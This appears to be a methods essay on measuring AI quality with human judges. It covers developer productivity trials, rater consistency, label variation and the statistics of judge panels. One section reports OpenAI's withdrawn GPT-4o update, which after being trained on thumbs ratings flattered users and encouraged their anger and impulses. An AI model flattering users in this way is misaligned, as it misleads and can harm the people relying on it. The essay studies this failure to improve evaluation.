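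$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. This figure is adjusted for task difficulty, because the tasks with AI were slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, the average times differed by 34%.

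The developers predicted the length of individual tasks fairly well, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But a speed-up is the difference between how long a task takes with AI and how long it takes without it, and the developers saw only one of these times for each task. They would still not have seen the other after another month of using AI.

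The developers logged their own hours, so the "actual" times were also human reports. The researchers compared the logs with screen recordings for many tasks. The trial therefore contrasts reports made after each task with an overall impression formed at the end, and the task-by-task reports are easier to check. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, so they could have been right that AI helped them and wrong only about the time.

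In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

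*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge how much it helps. The missing tasks affect these estimates too.

Self-reported gains are far larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. The respondents and their work differed from those in the trial, so the gap does not directly measure exaggeration. METR also has doubts about the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

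Ratings of single replies can also miss a problem that matters over longer use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

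OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users, with favourable results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

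This case gives only limited support for long observation, because OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. Far more people were using the model by then, and OpenAI's release checks had not included a test for flattery. The company also changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The case does show that people can approve of a model's individual replies even when its developer considers its behaviour harmful enough to withdraw.

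### Which version does the verdict cover?

By the time of that release, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, under the same name. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Two people who evaluated "GPT-4o", one on 20 April and the other on 26 April, would have judged different models, perhaps without realising it. OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) on the Sunday night, so behaviour changed again before the old model returned.

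An update can change the rate of bad outputs for any kind of question. The judges' verdicts still apply to the old outputs, but we can no longer use them to estimate the rate for the product people are using. The new version may behave the same way, but somebody has to test this. A sensible test is to give the new version some of the old inputs and have comparable judges assess its answers.

Becker and colleagues limited their claim to tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and warned that later models might speed up the same developers. METR now believes this has probably happened. Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI coding tools is applying it to tools the trial did not test.

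A protocol should record the exact model version, the system prompt, any tools the model could use, and the dates when the evaluators collected the outputs. The date of the judgement can also matter. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work in March 2025. Their median answer, 1.3 times, is about the tools of 2025, but they gave it from memory a year later.

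### Are late judgements worth the cost?

Late judgements can be expensive. The researchers who carried out the ideas for Si and colleagues worked about 4,400 hours in total. At the study's rates, their pay and bonuses come to about $114,000, compared with about $9,000 for the reviews. Immediate expert judgements cost far less, though they aren't cheap. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected about 3,000 of them in 242 hours, at an estimated value of $48,500, or roughly $16 each.

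A more serious objection is that consequences have many causes. A good research idea can fail because the person who tried it wrote poor code, and a headache may go away whatever the chatbot advised. Evaluators comparing two systems can deal with much of this problem by assigning people to them at random. Suppose 1,000 people with headaches are randomly assigned to get advice from system A and 1,000 from system B, and 700 of A's users and 600 of B's recover within a day. That difference of ten percentage points is good evidence that A's advice worked better, even though nobody can tell which of the 700 recovered because of it.

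Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random for this reason, and also had reviewers score each project's code quality and faithfulness to its idea. Projects based on human and AI ideas scored almost the same on both, so worse execution is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell more. Without a comparison like this, waiting longer to judge a single output may not make the judgement any better.

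Judges who know the outcome can also blame an output for bad luck. If an assistant recommends a route based on accurate traffic reports and a lorry then overturns on it, the advice was reasonable even though the user arrived late. Judges should see only what was known at the time when deciding whether advice was reasonable, but they need to know what happened next to decide whether it helped.

Evaluators who want late judgements at a reasonable cost can judge every output immediately and follow only a random subset. They then correct the early result:

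$$\hat{r} = \bar{e}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{l}_{\text{sub}} - \bar{e}_{\text{sub}})$$

The early rate of problems among all outputs is $\bar{e}_{\text{all}}$, and $\bar{e}_{\text{sub}}$ and $\bar{l}_{\text{sub}}$ are the early and late rates in the subset. Suppose judges immediately flag problems in 12% of 1,000 replies, and in 11% of the 200 replies in the subset. Once the consequences are known, they flag problems in 18% of the subset. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 replies is 12% + (18% − 11%), or 19%.

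The correction applies to the version that wrote those replies. If a model is updated as often as GPT-4o was, that version would usually be replaced before a six-month follow-up ended. Evaluators can measure consequences that appear sooner, such as whether a user had to ask the same question again within a week, but they then need evidence that these early signs predict the outcomes they care about.

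## When judges disagree with each other or with themselves, is somebody wrong?

If one person calls a chatbot's reply rude and another calls it polite, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have different ideas of rudeness. We can learn more by showing them both the reply again a few weeks later. If they repeat their answers, they probably have different standards, but if they swap answers, the original labels were little evidence of either person's standards.

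### How often judges repeat their own labels

Intra-rater agreement measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when judging the same items again. Researchers in natural language processing rarely report it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers from the field and found 56 that did. Many of the other papers had no need of such a measure. But even among the 56, most of those with a known interval between rounds repeated the items in the same session, when judges may remember their first answers.

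Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label the same texts again two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement with other judges | Agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
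| Does a phrase refer to anything? (The "it" in "it is raining" doesn't.) | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Nobody was very consistent. The steadiest judge repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least steady 67.5%.

The gap between the two columns is a rough measure of how much the judges' views really differ. Suppose judge $j$ calls a text offensive with probability $p_j$ each time they see it. Then, on average,

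$$D_{\text{between}} = D_{\text{within}} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two judges disagree, $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often one judge disagrees with their own earlier label, and $\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$ is the variance of the judges' probabilities. If half the judges always say "offensive" and the other half never do, $D_{\text{within}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{between}}$ is 50%. If every judge instead picks labels by tossing a fair coin, both are 50%.

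In the experiment, two judges disagreed 33.3% of the time, and a judge disagreed with their own earlier label 25.8% of the time. Lasting differences between people therefore account for about 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points. Tasks with three labels need a slightly longer formula, but the gap between the two rates has the same meaning. The true share could be smaller if some judges remembered their first answers, because memory makes people look more consistent than they are.

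These judges labelled text written by people, and the researchers had picked texts that earlier judges disagreed about, so we should expect more agreement on ordinary items. But a previous study used nearly all of an existing test set and found similar agreement. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 speakers of German and English decide whether 96 texts, also written by people, were hateful. When the speakers judged the texts again at least two weeks later, they agreed with themselves 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Half the texts were in the other language the second time, but this did not lower the agreement.

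The hate-speech judges varied more in consistency, from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone tossing a coin would repeat about half their labels, but the judge at 20.0% must have reversed most of theirs. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this, and the judge had passed every attention check.

Judges of AI responses seem much steadier in Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated how similar two responses were overall, in meaning and in form, giving each a separate score from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical). Each person rated three pairs a second time with the responses in the opposite order, and none of the 72 repeat ratings differed from the original by more than one point.

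Much of this steadiness comes from counting ratings one point apart as consistent. That is very lenient, because two different judges were also within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons. It can also hide a reversed verdict, since a move from 3 to 4 changes the result if an evaluator treats every rating of 4 or 5 as "similar". The judges repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning (67% to 79%). This is close to the crowd workers' 74%, although exact repetition is harder with five options than with two or three.

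The conditions were also easier. The repeats came in the same round as the originals, with as few as 12 items in between. Qiu and colleagues sampled pairs from across the range of similarity and did not seek out disputed ones. The judges didn't have to decide whether either response was good.

Some parts of a judgement may be steadier than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed in similar places (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but many of the labels changed (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). The expert had invented the labels and so knew them well, but they had no written definitions.

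Shvets suggests using this gap to tell human labels from AI ones. One reader is far too few to support that, and on one of the myths Google's Gemini model had almost the same gap as the expert. A more modest use would be to test whether judges of long AI answers are also more consistent with themselves about where an answer goes wrong than about what kind of error it contains.

### Do judges learn, or do they drift?

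A judge who changes a label may have learnt something since the first attempt. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to label AI-generated dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager. The judges chose from 20 techniques, such as flattery. They labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

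On average, the judges kept 65% of their original labels for a technique. Their time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, and their reported certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. But Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between judges, rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Markiewicz and colleagues think practice may have made the judges more competent, especially the psychologists and communication experts. Part of their evidence is that a language model learnt to spot the techniques slightly better from 30 examples with the later labels than from 30 with the earlier ones. Its score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the judges', was 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones.

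This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested the model against labels that the same judges had given in the two weeks between their first and final labels. The researchers had also held a question-and-answer session for the judges after the first 30 dialogues. Even if the judges had only picked up shared habits, their final labels would probably resemble the test labels more than their first ones did. Without trusted answers, the study can't separate learning from drift, which is a change in a judge's standard that brings it no closer to the criterion.

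Evaluators can distinguish learning from drift by mixing old items into later batches, including some with known answers. A judge who gets more of the known answers right is learning, while the standard of a judge who flags more and more replies as harmful without improving on the known answers is drifting.

Sometimes a new label is right because the world has changed. A reply stating a drug's maximum dose can be correct in March and wrong in June if the regulator lowers the limit in May. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) list "once done, forever valid" among seven myths about labelling and recommend collecting labels continuously.

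### Can we tell different views from confusion?

Abercrombie and colleagues combine the two kinds of agreement in what they call the reliability-stability matrix:

| | Judges mostly agree with each other | Judges often disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Judges repeat their own labels | Clear item | Differing views |
| Judges change their own labels | Shared errors, or a shift in public values | Ambiguous or difficult item, or careless judges |

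Suppose judges rate a chatbot's joke about priests twice. Some call it offensive both times and others call it harmless both times, which suggests that they have different views about such jokes. Now suppose the chatbot writes "Well, that went brilliantly" after a user describes a failed exam. If the same judges call the reply kind one week and cruel the next, they probably can't tell whether it is sarcastic. More context may be enough for them to rate the reply consistently, but ratings of the joke need to come from judges with a range of views.

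The matrix is a sensible idea, but its creators' test did not confirm it. Two researchers with experience in the field read the texts from the four-task experiment and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, subjective texts would show stable disagreement and ambiguous ones unstable disagreement. The three groups hardly differed, and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

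The test was weak because the two researchers rarely agreed on which texts belonged in which group. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 at best, for whether one sentence follows from another, and only 0.02 for whether a phrase refers to anything. If the groups are close to arbitrary, they can't predict much, so the result neither proves nor refutes the matrix.

Abercrombie and colleagues had also expected more stable disagreement about offensiveness and sentiment than about the two linguistic tasks. But the widest gap between the columns in the first table is 14 points, for whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 6 for offensiveness. People may have different but steady standards for what follows from a sentence. A strict reader might never accept that "a musician is performing" follows from "a man is playing a guitar", while a more relaxed reader always would.

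Judges who disagree with each other about a text also tend to change their own minds about it. In the hate-speech study, agreement between judges and judges' agreement with themselves had a correlation of 0.62 across texts, so relatively few texts showed clear, stable disagreement. A single repetition is also weak evidence about a particular judge and item, because someone guessing between two labels will repeat their first guess half the time. Evaluators should therefore use the matrix on groups of items or judges, and treat the result as a suggestion about what to check.

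### One right label or several?

On the traditional view, each item has one right label and any other label is an error. If so, collecting more labels should help. If five judges each have a 70% chance of being right about an item, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge has a 30% chance of noticing that ibuprofen is dangerous for a user who takes a blood thinner, a majority of five will notice it 16% of the time. The traditional view still seems correct for this item, because there is a fact about the two drugs and the judges who missed it made a mistake.

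Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that many questions about language have no single correct answer. In one of her examples, one person asks "Everything ok?" and the other replies "I'm just mad at my agent," which could plausibly mean yes or no. Plank prefers the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two readings can't both be right, and she keeps "error" for things like lapses of attention. She admits that separating errors from legitimate variation remains an open problem.

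Aroyo and Welty found similar cases in medical text. One sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply, people used the insecticide DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Judges disagreed about whether this sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, because a careful reader can infer it but the sentence doesn't state it. They all agreed about another sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line treatment. The disagreement shows which sentence is vague, and a researcher who kept only one label for each would lose that information.

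Aroyo and Welty go much further and claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and most closely related to consensus. One of their own examples gives a reason to doubt this. Medical experts read a sentence about a physician who identified "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease. They marked it as expressing that haemophilia causes the disease, apparently because they knew this to be true. Aroyo and Welty count this as a mistake, since the sentence never specifies the relationship. They can do so only because the question was about what the sentence expresses, which has an answer regardless of the experts' consensus.

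Whether a judge is wrong depends on the question the judge was asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Under descriptive guidelines, judges give their own views, so the labels work like a survey of opinions. Under prescriptive guidelines, judges apply a single view set out for them.

A descriptive question, such as "Do you find this reply rude?", asks for the judge's own opinion, so two people can answer differently and both be right. The only clear errors are slips, such as clicking the wrong button. Judges can be wrong in more ways when the instruction is prescriptive and gives them a rule to apply, such as "Mark the reply as rude if it contains an insult or tells the user to be quiet." Under that rule, a judge who doesn't mark a reply containing "you idiot" as rude because it seemed affectionate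 has made an error, even if many users would feel the same way.

The choice of approach should depend on the purpose. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a content moderation system, which has to apply one policy to everyone. A developer who wants to know how users will react to a chatbot's jokes should ask for the judges' own views. Evaluators make a mistake when they ask for opinions and then treat the minority's answers as errors. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one approach explicitly and documenting it.

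The hate-speech study used descriptive guidelines, which invite judges to give their own views, with a short definition of hate. This may help explain why its judges agreed so little with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.28). It doesn't explain why they changed a quarter of their own labels, because judges who give their own views can still give the same answer each time.

Prescriptive guidelines can also produce agreement of little value, because judges may agree on an answer that many of them think is false. Aroyo and Welty describe instructions that required judges to treat people's locations as fixed. The judges were supposed to mark "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital, although she had apparently left it. Evaluators who add a rule to settle a dispute should check that judges think it gives the right answer on the disputed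 items.

### What is lost when evaluators combine labels?

Suppose ten judges read a reply, and six call it safe and four call it unsafe. A majority vote records "safe", as it would if all ten had agreed. Voting reduces random error. In the hate-speech study, the majority's verdict on a text stayed the same 88.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a single judge's. But a verdict can be stable because the same side wins every time, and the result doesn't show how many judges were outvoted or what they objected to.

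In adjudication, the judges discuss the disputed items, or a more senior person decides. This works well if one of the four dissenters can point to a drug interaction the others missed. It works less well if nobody has new information, because the most confident or senior person may get their way. The final labels also don't show how much the judges disagreed. The two researchers who classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward settled their differences by discussing them with a third, so each disputed text ended up with one label, even in the task where their kappa had been 0.02.

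Some researchers discard the disputed items. Plank objects that this wastes data, and cites work in which models trained only on high-agreement items sometimes performed worse. In an evaluation, discarding disputed items would also remove the borderline replies that a developer most needs to know about.

The last option is to keep the whole distribution, in this case 60% "safe" and 40% "unsafe". Researchers can then check whether an automated judge is unsure about the same items as people. One measure that Plank discusses is cross-entropy:

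$$H = -\sum_c h_c \ln m_c$$

Here $h_c$ is the share of human judges who chose label $c$, and $m_c$ is the probability the automated judge gives that label. Lower scores are better. An automated judge that gives "safe" a probability of 99% scores 1.85 on our reply, while one that gives it 60% scores 0.67, although both would be marked correct against the majority label.

A distribution still doesn't show why judges disagree. The four dissenters may be careless, or they may be the only ones who read to the end. Estimating the distribution also takes many judges. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) warns that having too few judges hides the range of opinion just as combining their labels does, and Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 people per sentence before the distribution stabilised. Even with a distribution, a developer must eventually decide whether to release the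 system.

It is best to store every judge's label, as Plank also recommends, and to choose a decision rule separately. A developer who considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm might block any reply that at least two of ten judges call unsafe. Someone who disagrees with that rule can apply another to the same labels, which is impossible if only the majority verdict was stored.

### When judges agree and are wrong

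High agreement within one group of judges may not extend to another group. The two people who first labelled the hate-speech texts reportedly agreed almost perfectly. When the 22 new judges voted on the same texts, the majority matched the original labels only 71.7% of the time (kappa 0.44), and we can't tell which group was right.

To find out whether agreement goes with accuracy, we need items whose right answers become known. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used such items from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. People estimated the probability of world events and could explain their reasoning. In the last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of the explanations from 1 to 5, based on a checklist for good forecasting and without seeing the probability estimates. The researchers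 analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations, all written by people.

They scored each forecast with

$$B = (f - o)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. To allow for hard questions, the researchers compared each score with that of the median of other recent forecasts on the same question.

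The correlation between an explanation's average rating and the accuracy of its forecast was only 0.07. Ratings correlated much more strongly with length (0.62, using the square root of the word count), which had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.03). Once the researchers accounted for other features, extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast, but the raters gave it almost no weight. The raters tended to be right about which features to reward, such as concrete facts, and which to penalise, such as gut feeling, and were mainly wrong about how much each should count.

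Two raters agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.33. But each explanation had about 11 ratings on average, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.84. Another 11 forecasters would therefore have produced similar averages, almost as useless for predicting which forecasts were accurate. Averaging removed much of the raters' individual error but not their shared preference for long explanations.

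Some of the weak correlation is not the raters' fault. A good forecaster who says 80% should still be wrong one time in five, so nothing could predict the accuracy of single forecasts very well. The researchers also asked raters about usefulness and the checklist, not about whether the forecast would prove accurate. Scores based on GPT-4o's reading of the same explanations correlated better with accuracy, at 0.23, but the researchers had fitted the weights in those scores to accuracy in earlier seasons, and the raters had no such help. Ratings averaged over many explanations by the same person predicted that person's accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.40.

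The result also changed in a second set of forecasts, with different questions and raters who scored helpfulness. There, the ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly better than the 0.16 for scores based on GPT-4o. We shouldn't assume that people are always this bad at judging explanations, or that they would weight the features of an AI system's explanations in the same way. Evaluators can check by running the same comparison on AI answers they can verify. If answers with longer explanations get higher ratings but aren't correct more often, the ratings of answers that nobody can verify probably favour length too.

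## How many judges and items are enough, and does the result repeat?

Having a judge rate an item again reduces some errors but not others. A judge who was tired the first time may be more careful the second, but one who dislikes bullet points will probably still dislike them. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, estimates the size of each kind of error. Evaluators can use these estimates to calculate how reliable a larger evaluation would be before they pay for it.

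### Splitting the variance

The theory extends the equation behind the intraclass correlation:

$$x_{ijo} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijo}$$

As before, $a_i$ is the item's level and $b_j$ is how generous or strict judge $j$ is. The new term $c_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s lasting reaction to item $i$, such as a dislike of its layout, and $e_{ijo}$ is whatever changes from one occasion $o$ to the next. Evaluators can separate these last two terms only if some judges rate the same items at least twice. The variation between a judge's repeated ratings of an item estimates $\sigma^2_e$. Any further disagreement between judges, apart from constant differences in strictness, belongs to $\sigma^2_c$.

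Suppose a pilot study finds variances of 0.40 for items, 0.10 for judges, 0.20 for judges' lasting reactions to particular items and 0.30 for the rest, which changes with the occasion. If $n_j$ judges each rate every item on $n_o$ occasions, the reliability of the average scores for ranking the items is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \dfrac{\sigma^2_c}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_j n_o}}$$

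As in ICC(3,k), constant differences in strictness between judges don't count as error. But if the evaluator accepts only answers above a fixed score, the error in the denominator also includes the judges' variance, as $\sigma^2_b / n_j$.

| Design | Ratings per item | Reliability for ranking | Reliability against a fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 1 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 0.44 | 0.40 |
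| One judge, five times | 5 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.06) = 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Two judges, once each | 2 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15) = 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Five judges, once each | 5 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.04 + 0.06) = 0.80 | 0.77 |

Five ratings from one judge are slightly less reliable than one rating from each of two judges. Asking the same judge again reduces only the 0.30 error component, so even with a thousand ratings per item, the reliability for ranking could not exceed 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Adding a judge reduces both kinds of error, because the new judge has different lasting reactions and rates on a different occasion. The Spearman-Brown formula would predict 0.80 for any five ratings, which is right for five judges but much too high for one judge asked five times.

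Having the same judge rate an item again would help more if judges were less consistent with themselves, as they were in the two-week repeat studies. But a rating from a new judge would reduce the error from that inconsistency just as much. The main reason to repeat some ratings is to find out how large each kind of error is.

Like agreement coefficients, these predictions apply only to judges and items similar to those in the pilot. The variances are also estimates, and a pilot with three judges provides very little information about how much judges in general differ in strictness.

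Chew and colleagues estimated a similar split for real labels, using an existing dataset. Four people had labelled 500 pairs of human-written sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, and had explained each label. Two months later, the same four people checked all the labels and explanations, including their own, under blind conditions. The table gives the variance from each source for three outcomes.

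| Outcome | Items | Person who labelled | Person who checked | Particular pairs of people | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | – | – | 0.05 |
| People reject their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 | – | – | – |
| The checker accepts a label | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.23 | – |

Items are the largest source of variation in the first row, and people account for nearly all of it in the second. The split therefore depends on whether an error means a departure from the consensus or from one's own considered view. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is better described as having a right answer for each person than a single one shared by everyone. Four people are weak evidence for this, because one person who rejected an unusual number of their own labels could produce most of the 1.41.

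The numbers also aren't shares of all disagreement, because the table leaves out the variance from the randomness of individual verdicts. This type of model fixes that variance at about 3.29 on the table's log-odds scale.

The third row shows how much strictness can matter. By the model's estimates, an average checker accepts an average label about 91% of the time, and a checker one standard deviation stricter accepts it about 77% of the time.

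### Estimating each judge's severity

Evaluators can try to correct for such differences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, discuss two habits that distort ratings: severity, which is a tendency to score low, and centrality, which is a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. They recommend item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In the version they use, the many-facet Rasch model, the AI output takes the place of the person sitting the test. For a yes-or-no judgement, the model is

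$$\ln \frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - s_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $j$ approves output $i$, $\theta_i$ is the output's quality and $s_j$ is the judge's severity. If an output has a quality of 1, a lenient judge with a severity of −1 approves it 88% of the time, and a strict judge with a severity of 1 approves it 50% of the time. For scores on a scale, the model adds a threshold $\tau_k$ for each step:

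$$\ln \frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij(k-1)}} = \theta_i - s_j - \tau_k$$

$P_{ijk}$ is the probability of score $k$. A judge who rarely gives a 1 or a 5 needs their own thresholds, because a single severity value can't describe that habit.

The model can separate item quality from judge strictness only if the judges rate some of the same items. Suppose Anna gives 100 replies an average of 4.2, and Ben gives 100 different replies an average of 3.6. Ben may be stricter, or his replies may be worse. If both also rate 20 shared replies and Ben's scores for those average 0.6 lower than Anna's, strictness probably explains the gap.

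Other researchers apply these methods to automated judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits how severely language models score essays, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch models to evaluate language models. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues use a more flexible item response model that describes how annotators vary rather than seeking a consensus.

A severity correction helps only a little because it assumes that a judge is equally strict about everything. In the worked example, it would remove only the 0.10 of variance that comes from differences in judges' overall strictness, raising a single judge's reliability against a fixed score from 0.40 to 0.44. A judge's dislike of particular items would remain. The correction can also discard expertise, for instance if a pharmacist scores medication advice low because she notices more dangers.

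Careful design can prevent much of the problem. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in translated documents. The documents came in 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese versions, nearly all from machine translation systems. Three translators rated every version of each document, and the researchers used subsets of these ratings to simulate thousands of smaller studies.

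Their measure of stability, the stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs of simulated studies with the same design whose results match. A pair matches only if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second. This is a strict test, because one reversal among many systems counts as a failure.

Giving all versions of a document to the same translator roughly doubled this probability for English–German, compared with assigning versions freely. A harsh translator then lowers every system's score rather than only some of them. Correcting the scores afterwards, by subtracting each translator's average and dividing by the standard deviation, helped most when versions had been assigned freely.

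### More items or more judges?

With a fixed budget, rating one item a second time means rating one fewer item overall. Riley and colleagues compared one rating for each of $n$ documents with two ratings for each of $n/2$ documents. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings, so they recommend one rating per item.

The reason is clear from the error in a system's average score. Suppose the budget $B$ pays for $K$ ratings of each of $N$ items, and each rating comes from a different, randomly chosen judge. The variance of the average is

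$$\frac{\sigma^2_a}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{NK} = \frac{K\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_w}{B}$$

Here $\sigma^2_w$ is the variance between ratings of the same item, which is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60 in the worked example. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.032 for 1,000 items rated once and 0.051 for 200 items rated five times. With noisier judges, the two standard errors would be closer, but the one for 1,000 items would always be smaller.

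When two of the English–Chinese translators ranked the systems on a single document, their rank correlation averaged 0.29. Over all the documents they had both rated, it was 0.85, because their disagreements about individual documents largely cancelled out.

Three other papers, all by the same four researchers, often recommend many judges per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues fitted a simulation to real ratings of toxic or offensive posts. For each item, the simulation generates $K$ responses from a panel of people, $K$ from a good model that responds just as the panel does, and $K$ from a worse model whose responses are somewhat distorted. The researchers then look for the smallest total number of ratings at which a significance test detects the difference between the models.

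How many judges and items are enough depends on how the test scores the models. When the score was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response and the panel's, more ratings per item helped, in some cases up to 100 or more. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings of each. When the score was the number of items on which one model came closer to the panel than the other, adding items helped more than adding ratings. If one model's error changes from 0.10 to 0.11 and the other's is 0.12, the first model is still closer, so estimating each error more precisely often doesn't change the count.

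A single label can be a bad guide to the spread of opinion. Suppose 60% of people consider a reply offensive. Model A answers "offensive" 60% of the time, matching people exactly, while model B does so 70% of the time. If we take one answer from a person and one from each model, A disagrees with the person 48% of the time and B only 46% of the time, so the worse model looks slightly better. If we take 100 answers from people and 100 from each model, A's share of "offensive" answers differs from the people's share by about 6 percentage points on average, and B's by about 10.

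Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Forest vs Tree*, using unordered labels from five datasets. They made the worse model by replacing 30% of its label probabilities with noise. They defined accuracy as how often a model's most common label matches the panel's. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and the panel's shares of each label. The table shows the design with the fewest total ratings at which the worse model could be detected with each score, written as the approximate number of items times the ratings per item.

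| Ratings used | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 × 1 | 8 × 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 × 1 | 6 × 80 |
| Offensiveness, judges from 21 countries | 1,250 × 2 | 7 × 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 × 1 | 6 × 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

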